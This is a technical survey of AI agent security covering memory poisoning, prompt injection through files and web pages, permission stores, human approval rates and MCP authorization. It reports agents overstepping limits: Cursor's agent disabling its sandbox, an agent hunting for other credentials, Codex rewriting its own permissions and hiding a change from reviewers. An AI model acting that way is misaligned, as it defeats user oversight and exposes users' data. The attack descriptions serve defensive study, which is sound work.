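Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a failure rate of 0.21%, which would be excellent for a spam filter, can't be good enough for a component that security depends on. In many agents, the model has become a central part of the TCB, and its behaviour is probabilistic. They contrast it with the processor setting that prevents a machine from running data as code, which holds every time. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can look for those. Engineers can't prove that a model will always apply a policy, as they sometimes can for conventional code. And because a model computes with continuous numbers, an attacker can use optimisation to search for text that looks harmless but changes the model's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on such a base may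 be impossible, and recommend checking the model's decisions against outside facts that don't vary. SkillFence, for example, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood a request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* appears to contradict this, because it excludes the model from the TCB. It treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB, perhaps with a hidden backdoor or goals of its own. The monitor must withstand hostile requests from the model, as an operating system must withstand hostile programs.

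The two papers come from many of the same institutions and analyse the same eleven attacks, but they mostly address different questions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the way many agents work now, while the later paper sets out how designers should build them. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from the papers' definitions. Christodorescu and colleagues define a TCB as something an attacker cannot influence. A model that reads an attacker's email doesn't fit that definition and is, in Ross Anderson's terms, trusted but not trustworthy.

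An agent's model is in the TCB for a security property if an attacker who replaced the model could break that property. This is true of the assistant with standing permission to send email, so its model's injection rate is a direct measure of risk. If a monitor lets messages go only to John's address, a replaced model cannot email the report to anyone else. The model is then outside the TCB for that property, and a lower injection rate only reduces the number of blocked messages.

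The same model remains in the TCB for other properties. It could send nothing, or send John last year's report, and the monitor would not flag either.

Someone also has to write the policy. If a second model derives it from the user's request, that model becomes part of the TCB, because it could name the wrong recipient. This is still an improvement if the second model reads only the request, because an attacker's email then can't reach it. The translation into a policy remains unreliable, however.

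No monitor that only checks whether actions are permitted would have caught the false Metro Hail fare in the ride-sharing attacks. The execution manager inflated the fare while calling only the tools on its list and sending no data to anyone it shouldn't have. If the user wants to be sure that the fares are correct, any model that reads them and writes the answer is in the TCB, unless ordinary code copies the numbers from each tool straight to the screen.

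## Central memory

Memory outlasts the conversation, unlike the planner's other inputs. A hostile tool output normally leaves the context window when the session ends. But if the hub stores a fact or an instruction from that output, the planner may read it weeks later, when the user is working on something else with a different tool.

### What the hub stores

IsolateGPT's hub has a long-term memory, which it keeps in an ordinary database, and a working memory, which it feeds to the planner. Wu and colleagues put three kinds of record in long-term storage:

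- the full history of messages between the user and every spoke
- summaries, which a language model writes by working through the history in pieces that fit its context window
- pairs of entities and values, such as "John" and an email address, which a language model also extracts from the history

The hub keeps summaries and pairs for each spoke as well as for the whole system, which lets it identify what data a spoke lacks. Its working memory consists of a few recent messages and all the summaries. The pairs stay in the database until the hub needs one. Each spoke's memory has the same layout but covers only conversations with its tool.

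To see how an item moves between tools, suppose an attacker edits a contact list in the user's cloud drive, replacing John's address with their own.

1. The user asks the drive tool what has changed in the list. The drive's spoke replies that John in finance has a new address, and the hub operator displays the reply and logs it.
2. A model processes the log. It adds the change to the summary and stores the new address under John's name.
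3. A week later, the user asks the assistant to email the annual report to John. The planner reads the summary and chooses the email tool, and the operator looks up John's address.
4. The email spoke prepares a message to the attacker.

As with a poisoned tool description, every request matches the plan, so the hub gives no warning. The user could still notice the address when the hub asks permission to share it or the email tool asks for confirmation, but by then the address looks like something that has been in the assistant's memory for a while.

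### Two ways into the trusted base

A central memory enlarges the TCB through both reads and writes. An attacker who can read it gets data from every tool the user has used, including tools the attacker has never accessed. The TCB for keeping all that data secret therefore includes the database, the code that searches it, and any model that has the memory's summaries in its context.

Writing to the hub's memory affects integrity because stored text shapes later plans. The model that writes the summaries is in the TCB for every later task that relies on them, and so is any tool whose output it summarises. This removes part of the benefit of isolation, since a tool that a task doesn't use stays outside that task's TCB only if it has left nothing harmful in the hub's memory.

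### SpAIware

A 2024 attack on ChatGPT leaked a user's conversations by writing to its memory. ChatGPT's Memories feature saves facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a security researcher put instructions on a website, which the model saved as a memory when the user asked ChatGPT's macOS app to look at the page. In every later conversation, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server by including them in the web address of an invisible image it loaded from there.

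*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the attack to three failures. Memories was presumably meant to be a trusted record of the user's preferences, so it belonged to the TCB, yet third-party text could change it. The app could also contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. No mechanism stopped information from flowing from the trusted store to an untrusted server.

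In May 2024 the researcher reported that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. After a demonstration of the full attack in June, OpenAI released a fix in September that blocked the use of images to send data out, but a web page could still write to memory, according to Embrace The Red. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack in which a shared file planted instructions in memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each query.

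### How often memory poisoning works

A poisoned memory does harm only if the system stores it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Published success rates may cover one of these stages or all of them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for example, counts only successfully stored memories when it calculates how often a memory influences the agent. If 90% of poisoned memories are stored and 60% of those influence the agent, the full attack succeeds 54% of the time.

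Experiments also differ in how much access they give the attacker. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, in which the attacker is just another user of the agent. The attacker adds plausible reasoning steps to an ordinary question, so that the agent produces and stores reasoning that leads from the victim's topic to the attacker's target. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the added text. MINJA stored its memories more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises these tests for using largely idealised conditions. MINJA also needs a memory that several users share, which a personal assistant doesn't normally have.

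An outsider who can only get the assistant to read a document is a more realistic threat to a hub. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested this in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. To get the memories stored, they used one reusable block of text that two language models had refined by trial and error. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved a poisoned memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted 60–89% of the time, depending on the model. The complete attack chain succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of conversation tests and in up to 66% of agent tasks related to the attacker's goal.

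*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tests an attacker who can send only one email. The email plants an instruction that stays dormant until the user mentions money, health, tax, legal trouble or identity documents. The instruction then makes the assistant email the user's message to the attacker. A search program rewrote the attacker's email for up to 40 rounds, trying eight versions in each. With 100 harmless sessions between the email and the trigger, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% against GPT-5-mini.

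Two unrelated 2026 papers share the name *MemPoison*. The May paper describes an attack that gets past memory systems that store only selected facts, and succeeds up to 95% of the time. In the July paper's benchmark of ten undefended agents, poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Memories from tool results or other agents consistently did more damage than those from user input. This is a risk for a hub because its memory fills up with text from its tools.

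### Labels, separate stores and rules for writing

Screening memories for suspicious content doesn't work well, because a poisoned memory can be an ordinary sentence, like the one about John's new address. Moderation filters and memory sanitisation failed against MINJA for this reason. A filter can't simply look for the attacker's wording either, since the model that writes the memory may rephrase it, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

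Several defences therefore consider where the text came from. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provenance label for each item in memory, which stays attached when the system retrieves the item or derives something new from it. In the paper's example, a software team uses a chain of agents. A hostile comment on a code change gets into one agent's summary, which the system archives. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted context and releases malicious code. A label would show that the summary contains text from an outsider. However, a summary of mixed sources has to take the label of its least trusted source, so a hub that summarises everything together would soon have very little trusted memory left.

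Giving each tool its own memory limits how far a poisoned item can spread. IsolateGPT's spokes already have separate memories, but the hub's central memory bypasses that separation. Separation also does little when one tool can both receive the attack and carry it out. An email tool reads strangers' messages and sends mail, so a Trojan Hippo instruction in its own memory could still work whenever the user discusses something sensitive with that tool.

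Other defences restrict how untrusted text can affect what is stored in memory. Das and colleagues tested four, including one that stores only the user's prompts and one that limits the length of a memory. These defences cut attack success to 0–5% in most configurations, and the strictest, which Das and colleagues describe as provably secure, cut it to 0% in all of them. When another team ran the benchmark on different models, 10% of attacks still succeeded against GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, under the strictest defence with two of the memory types. The security proof may rest on conditions that the second set-up didn't meet.

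### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design by the team that found this exception, lets untrusted text into memory but controls how it gets out.

One design divides the work between two models. A protected model plans and calls tools, while a reader model searches untrusted memory and can't call any tools. The system labels each item by the channel it came through. Text the user typed is trusted, but tool output, error messages and text the user pasted are not. The protected model can't read untrusted items. Instead, it gets an opaque handle, a reference it can pass to a tool without seeing the text.

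When the protected model passes a handle to a tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact text, its source and the tool's name. A person or another model accepts or rejects the text. Accepting it creates a trusted copy that the protected model can read and reuse with that tool, while the original stays untrusted.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, a web search for a dentist returns a page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, and a summary of the page goes into memory. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to their sister. The protected model has only the typed request and a handle, so the hidden instruction can't change its plan. If the reader extracts the instruction instead of the number, the gate displays it and the user can refuse.

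Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design and checked both in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. One of them, Action Integrity, covers tools the system classes as sensitive, such as email. Each value that reaches such a tool must exactly match something the user typed or something the user accepted for that tool. This holds for any attack, any behaviour by the models and any number of steps.

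Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They have the same trusted starting state, typed input, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted content can differ in any way. DT stands for everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh for the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. The theorem is:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

An attacker therefore can't change the agent's behaviour without also changing something in the record of the gate.

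Both theorems assume that labels depend only on the source, that stored items never change and that the display is accurate. Action Integrity also assumes that users accept a value only if they want that tool to have it. A careless person can violate this assumption, and so can a model acting as the verifier. Reasoning Integrity assumes that the attack doesn't affect what the user types, which is an idealisation because people react to what they see on the screen.

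The computer check covers a model of the single-user system. It doesn't show that a deployed program matches the model. It also excludes timing leaks, the full handling of batched requests, and an extension that lets many users share approved memories.

PerMIT's own trusted base contains:

- the input channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text and tool output
- the list of tools and their division into sensitive and less sensitive ones
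- the code that compares values, resolves handles and splits typed input into units
- the storage for trusted items
- the display and the audit log

Under the membership test, whoever decides at the gate belongs on this list too.

Jiang and colleagues leave the models out of the TCB, but the planner belongs in it for the property that only John receives the annual report. An approval covers one value and one tool, but not the other fields in the call or the purpose. If the user once typed a colleague's address or approved it for email, the protected model can use it again without asking. It could then send the report to that colleague by mistake, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a loss of usefulness outside their threat model. PerMIT's contribution is to stop hidden text in memory from causing this mistake.

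### The price of separation

Hubs share memory between tools because users want to carry context from one to another. In Wu and colleagues' example, a user books a trip with a travel tool and then asks the assistant to cancel their meetings for those days. The calendar tool gets the dates from the hub's summaries. If each tool had only its own memory, the user would have to repeat the dates or approve a transfer.

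Jiang and colleagues used the Trojan Hippo benchmark to measure how several restrictions affect memory performance and attack success. Each cell in the table gives the average score across seven memory capabilities, followed by the attack success rate.

| Memory design | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 17% / 0% |
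| Searchable memory, no defence | 86% / 0% | 73% / 10% | 68% / 80% | 99% / 20% |
| Searchable memory, strictest policy | 47% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 67% / 0% |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 97% / 0% | 93% / 10% | 91% / 10% | 89% / 0% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 93% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 83% / 0% |

None of these designs gives each tool its own memory. A design that did would probably score between those with no memory and those with a shared one. The strictest policy stopped every attack on searchable memory, but under it at least one of the seven capabilities fell to zero for each model.

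PerMIT did much better, although some of the improvement may come from its reader, which searches memory differently from the other designs. GPT-5.4 lost 16 points compared with undefended memory. Few attacks succeeded even with a gate that accepted everything, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner seems to provide much of the protection.

The 0% attack success rates that Jiang and colleagues report are less certain than they look. All their rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attacks per configuration, and an attack that works 10% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about one time in eight. They also haven't tested attacks optimised to fool the model at the gate.

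Harmless tasks triggered about one confirmation request each. When the agent's own model decided whether to approve these requests, it wrongly rejected 9–14% of them, and two smaller models wrongly rejected 8–32%. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how much work the gate would create for a person.

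## Stored permissions and the people who approve

PerMIT's gate, IsolateGPT's warnings and the example assistant's confirmation box all rely on a person to decide whether the agent may go ahead. How well they protect the user depends on how carefully that person decides and on whether the agent saves the approval and reuses it later without asking, as many agents do.

### From a dialog to a saved rule

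When the email tool in IsolateGPT needs the annual report from the cloud drive, the hub shows the user a permission dialog. Wu and colleagues offer three kinds of approval, modelled on iOS and Android permissions.

| Approval | How long it lasts | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | A single action | This request for the report |
| Session | Until the system shuts down | Every exchange between the email and drive tools in that session |
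| Permanent | Until the user revokes it | Every exchange between the two tools |

If the user chooses permanent approval, the hub saves a rule that lets the two tools exchange data. The next time the email tool requests a file, the hub operator finds the rule and relays the request without showing a dialog. The rule covers the whole drive, though the user was thinking about only one report, and it stays in force if the email tool changes. Wu and colleagues warn that a tool with permanent permission may be hacked or become malicious.

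Wu and colleagues don't allow permanent approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. This leaves two gaps. App developers can specify which of their own actions are irreversible, so the rule depends on store reviewers to catch false labels. A user can also permanently allow a tool to send data to its developer's servers, although nobody can recall the data once it has left the computer. An email tool with permanent approval to read the drive and send data to those servers could copy the entire drive to its developer without asking the user again. Wu and colleagues call their permission model preliminary.

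Users of Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer, can write allow-rules for commands that no longer need approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by hand. It reports that 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed every program in a language such as Python. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or contact a server. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

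Many people write these broad rules for convenience, so the permission store ends up with far more authority than any one task needs.

### When the agent can write its own permissions

The permission store is in the TCB because a reference monitor enforces whatever policy the store contains. If an attacker adds a rule that lets the assistant email anyone, the report will still leak even if the monitor works perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires that an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer set the policy, and that outside content be unable to expand permissions on its own.

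Coding agents can often change their own permission settings, because they need to edit files to do their job and the settings are files on the same disk. An attacker who hijacks the planner can make it change the policy first, then take harmful actions that the new policy allows. This puts the planner back in the trusted computing base, along with every text that can influence it.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe such an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. A prompt injection made Amp edit its own settings file, either to add commands to the list it ran without approval or to connect it to a server the attacker controlled. Either edit let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder changes a system's security settings to gain more access. They recommend that agents be unable to change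 security-critical settings files and that a person approve every change.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes a similar attack on a customer's computer, using a malicious file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Programmers put files with this name in a project to tell coding agents how to work there, and the agents read them automatically. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install malware. Forever's software blocked the installation.

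The company then tested the file, and Help Net Security reported the results in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers gave Codex any task in that folder, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

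Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, and about half the time this file got the agent to save a setting that sent its traffic to their server. The traffic included the user's login token, which they used to take over the account. Claude Code normally asks a person before it makes such a change, so in ordinary use the attack would probably also need someone to approve the change carelessly.

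Nobody knows how the original file got onto the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and found that about half its customers run a coding agent in that folder. The file could therefore plausibly have come from a website, but the company hasn't shown that this attacker used one.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is doing what it was built to do. This is convincing for the instructions but not for the settings, because an agent can follow a project's instructions without being able to change its own permissions for the entire computer. Write-protecting the settings would not have stopped Codex from installing the package once, but would have kept the attack from spreading to later sessions.

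Claude Code has a partial protection of this kind in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, checks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the default rules block the agent from changing its own permission settings. A model applies these rules, so they are less reliable than keeping the settings in a file the agent can't write to.

A project's files can also contain hostile settings. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish summary of a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a setting in these files run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file, distributed as part of a coding challenge, that security scanners missed for several days.

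NVIDIA reported that a compromised software library can write an AGENTS.md file that makes Codex slow down the user's program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of the compromised library. That is fair regarding access to the computer, since the library already runs code there, but the file also makes the agent hide a change from the people who are supposed to check its work.

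### Credentials kept with the permissions

Unlike a saved rule, which has an effect only in the system that enforces it, a stolen credential works from anywhere. Someone who copies the drive's login token can open the drive from another computer, and the hub won't show a dialog. An attacker who can only read the permission store may therefore do as much harm as one who can change it.

| Credential | What someone who reads it can typically do |
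|---|---|
| Login token for the AI service | Use the account as its owner |
| SSH key | Log in to the servers that accept the key |
| Token for npm, a public library of JavaScript code | Publish altered versions of the developer's packages |
| Cloud credentials | Read data or run programs, within the account's permissions |
| One token shared by the email and drive tools | Read both the mail and the files, whichever tool leaked the token |

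A stolen long-lived key works until someone notices the theft and cancels it, while a short-lived one may expire before the attacker can use it. Sharing a token between tools undoes part of the benefit of isolating them. If the email and drive tools run in separate spokes but use the same token, an attacker who takes over one can get into both services. The services' logs may not show which tool made a request, and cancelling the token cuts off both tools.

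ETN reports that Check Point searched about 46,500 published software packages and found 428 that accidentally included Claude Code's local settings file. Roughly 33 of these files, or about one in 13, contained working credentials.

Agents also search for credentials when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes an incident from its internal log in which an agent hit a login error and searched the computer's settings for other tokens it could use.

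A third way to lose credentials is through the agent's own software. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test, also by Forever Security, of the browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local file that the user opened with one click could read the rest of the disk. On the researchers' machine, this exposed SSH keys and npm tokens. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of October 29.

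After a prompt injection caused the coding agent Devin to leak secrets, Christodorescu and colleagues responded by proposing that agents be able to read files of secrets only when the task requires it. A hub could go further and never show credentials to the planner or the tools. Ordinary code would check the permission and then add the credential to the outgoing request. This code would be in the TCB, but it could be small enough to inspect. A leak would also do less damage if, each time one agent passed work to another, the new token carried less authority than the previous one.

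### How often people refuse

Users belong to the TCB because they grant authority and decide whether to heed a warning. In PerMIT they also label data, since accepting a piece of text creates a trusted copy. Some designs list the human operator in their TCB. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the "human weak link" among its security principles, which means designers have to plan for people who misunderstand a prompt or set a policy too broadly.

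IsolateGPT's evaluation instead assumed that users reject every request that comes with a warning. This is doubtful, given that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, whose earlier figure was 93%. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

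The decline is consistent with fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with automatic checks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

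These figures give a rough estimate for IsolateGPT. In its largest test, 7.6% of attacks led to a dialog. If users refused 13.6% of those, about 6.6% of all attacks would succeed, compared with 20.2% against the shared-context agent. Isolation would prevent about two thirds of the successful attacks, but users' refusals would account for only one percentage point of the reduction. IsolateGPT's users might do better than the testers because its dialogs include explicit warnings, although its frequent false alarms would reduce this benefit.

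Some prompts give users almost no choice. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about the built-in browsers on the grounds that the user had agreed to trust the project folder. Anthropic accepted a report that another company filed a day later. Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman gave no figures, but someone who wants to work on a project has an obvious reason to agree, and the prompt doesn't identify which file is hostile.

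Leaving the decision to an agent doesn't necessarily help, because similar tricks work on agents. ClickFix is a scam in which a web page persuades people to paste a malicious command into their computer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe "AI ClickFix", which targets agents that operate a computer through its screen. A page told the agent to click a button, which secretly copied a command, and then to paste it into a terminal. They suggest asking the user before an agent moves text from the browser to the terminal, but acknowledge that this burdens the user with deciding which instructions are safe.

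In Forever's test of Cursor, another coding tool, the safeguards failed one after another. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent read the command and asked to run it. The user could approve it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but according to Help Net Security, the agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1.

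### Fewer questions for the user

Designers can't simply remove the user from approval decisions, because the user often knows something that isn't in any policy. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had taken a dangerous action beyond what the user wanted, and the checking model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

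But few people seem to check that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. Auto mode also adds another model to the TCB. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, got Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent mode to run malicious code.

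It may be better to have users review plans than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably bad rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people read the plans. A plan is also easier to judge than a shell command. But approving a plan doesn't protect the user if a file the agent opens later changes what the agent does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work on planners that reduce the number of approval requests, without making the agent less useful, by taking account of where data came from.

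Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention. A company could block its assistant from emailing anyone outside the company, and the block would work as well after 50 requests as after one. However, somebody has to keep the limits up to date. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuration. The email rule would also block the assistant from sending the report to John if he worked for a client, and someone would then have to approve an exception.

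Such exceptions need a confirmation that the agent can't influence. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard could approve its own request if the dialog appeared on the same screen. The display has to be accurate too. In Forever's test of GitHub Copilot, a web page could choose the address shown in the built-in browser, so a fake page appeared under the address of GitHub's login page.

A safer design would send the confirmation to a separate device, such as the user's phone. The code that sends the email would supply the details, so the user would see the actual file name and John's full address. This would prevent an agent from faking the approval, but people could still get used to tapping "yes". The hub should therefore request confirmation rarely, for example when the agent tries to send a file to an address the user has never written to.

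## Messages between components and the dispatch of tool calls

A user's approval protects the annual report only if the agent then does exactly what the user approved. That depends on two pieces of ordinary code, the message layer and the dispatcher. If only John is to receive the report, this code has to guarantee four things about every message:

- the component named as the sender really sent it
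- nobody altered it on the way, for example by replacing John's address
- its format is valid, so the receiver can't misread it
- if it is a tool call, it results from a decision that the system authorised

The last guarantee is easy to overlook, because a tool call is only structured text and looks the same whoever wrote it.

### IsolateGPT's message protocol

IsolateGPT's hub and spokes run as separate processes, and only their operators can exchange messages. When the email spoke needs the annual report, the exchange described by Wu and colleagues goes as follows:

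1. The email spoke's operator asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file. It sends only a session identifier and the function's name.
2. The hub operator finds a tool that offers the function. It replies with a temporary identifier and two formats, one for the request and one for the answer, but leaves out the tool's name.
3. The email spoke's operator writes the request in the given format, with help from its model, and sends it to the hub.
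4. The hub operator relays the request to the drive's spoke.
5. The drive's operator checks the format before its model sees the request. The model uses the tool, and the operator checks the format of the answer and returns it to the hub.
6. The hub operator relays the answer, and the email spoke's operator checks the format again before its own model reads it.

The user must consent to the initial query, the request and the answer, unless a saved permission covers them. The temporary identifier lets the hub match each message to an exchange it has opened, so a spoke can't invent a collaboration. Wu and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could still infer the partner's name from indirect signs.

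Tool developers supply the formats, and app-store reviewers check them in advance. The system drops any message that doesn't match its format, without involving the user.

### What a type check lets through

A format specifies the type of each field, such as a number, a date or a piece of text. Checking the type stops malformed data, but data that passes the check may still be false or unsafe.

| Field | What the check stops | What it lets through |
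|---|---|---|
| Whole number | A sentence in place of a fare | A fare that is $10 too high |
| Date | A paragraph of text | The wrong day |
| Web address | Text that isn't an address | A valid address with the user's private data in it |
| Free text | Almost nothing | Instructions to the model that reads it |

Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could check dates, numbers and web addresses without involving the user. Leaving the user out seems risky for web addresses, since the SpAIware attack sent out whole conversations by putting them in the web address of an image. For free text, IsolateGPT relies on the user to notice hostile instructions.

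A type check also doesn't show who chose the value. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that a call can be well formed even if an attacker's text determined the tool, file path and approval status.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws of this kind in add-on tools for Strands, its open-source kit for building agents. *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a tool for making web requests. A developer could restrict a password or token to approved websites, but the model could set a proxy, a server that relays the request. A valid call to an approved website could then pass through an attacker's machine. *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns memory tools that separated customers only by a text field called the namespace, which the model could also set. Another customer's namespace would pass a type check because it is a valid string. Ordinary code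 should set fields like these from the user's login so that the model cannot choose them.

### Proving who is calling a remote tool

IsolateGPT's hub starts its own spokes, so it can identify the processes it communicates with. If a cloud drive runs on another company's server, though, the agent has to prove whom it acts for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gained its first full set of rules for this in March 2025, when it adopted OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets an app act for a user with a token instead of a password.

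A token can still end up at the wrong server. For example, a malicious weather tool could obtain the token for the user's drive and use it to access the drive. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol began requiring agents to name the server they want a token for, so that malicious servers can't obtain tokens meant for others. The November 2025 version also requires servers to reject tokens issued for other servers and forbids them to pass such tokens on. It lets agents request extra permissions in stages, so an agent that has only read files so far doesn't need permission to delete them.

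The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. It also changed several security rules:

- When a login service includes its name in a reply, the agent has to check that name before exchanging the login code for a token. This prevents an attacker from mixing up two services.
- The exact wording in the Model Context Protocol requires agents to store their own credentials separately for each login service and never to use them with another.
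- A server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request, so every prompt traces back to something the user or agent started.
- Each request names its tool in a header as well as in the body, and servers have to reject it if the two disagree.

The last rule matters when a company puts a gateway in front of its tools, because the gateway can decide from the header whether to let a request through. If the server ran whatever the body named, an attacker could get a deletion past the gateway by writing "search" in the header and "delete" in the body.

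With sessions removed, a server that needs confirmation before it deletes three files sends the state of the task to the agent, which returns it with the user's answer. The example in the release candidate of the Model Context Protocol encodes the list of files in a form that anyone can decode and change. The server therefore has to sign this state or check it again when it comes back, or a hostile client could swap the files after the user has agreed.

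Authorization is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the authorization rules exclude tools that run on the user's own computer through an interface called STDIO. These tools should instead take their credentials from the computer's environment variables. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that under all three, a process could read the environment variables, including secret keys, of another process run by the same user.

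### The dispute over STDIO

To use a local tool through STDIO, the agent starts a program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The settings contain the command that starts the program, and MCP's software library runs that command. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a vulnerability at the root of MCP, because the library runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the library returns an error, but only after running the command.

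This is dangerous when an outsider can influence the command. OX Security, which sells security software, found several ways to do so:

| Product | How the command got in |
|---|---|
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach the server could submit a command without logging in. More than 915 installations were publicly accessible. |
| Letta AI | The website offered only other types of connection, but the server still accepted STDIO when researchers altered a request. |
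| Flowise | The server allowed only certain programs, but one of them, `npx`, could run any other command. |
| Windsurf | A malicious website got the coding agent to add a command to its own settings file, and the command ran at once. |

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said it was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security objected that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same problem.

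Anthropic reasonably argues that a function for starting programs must run commands, and running a command the developer wrote is not a fault. But its reply applies only when users edit settings on their own computers and see the change. In LangFlow, the command came over the network, and Windsurf changed its settings file without showing the user what would change.

OX Security reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. But it also says the function is dangerous only where untrusted input reaches the command, so these totals probably include many safe installations. The stronger evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms.

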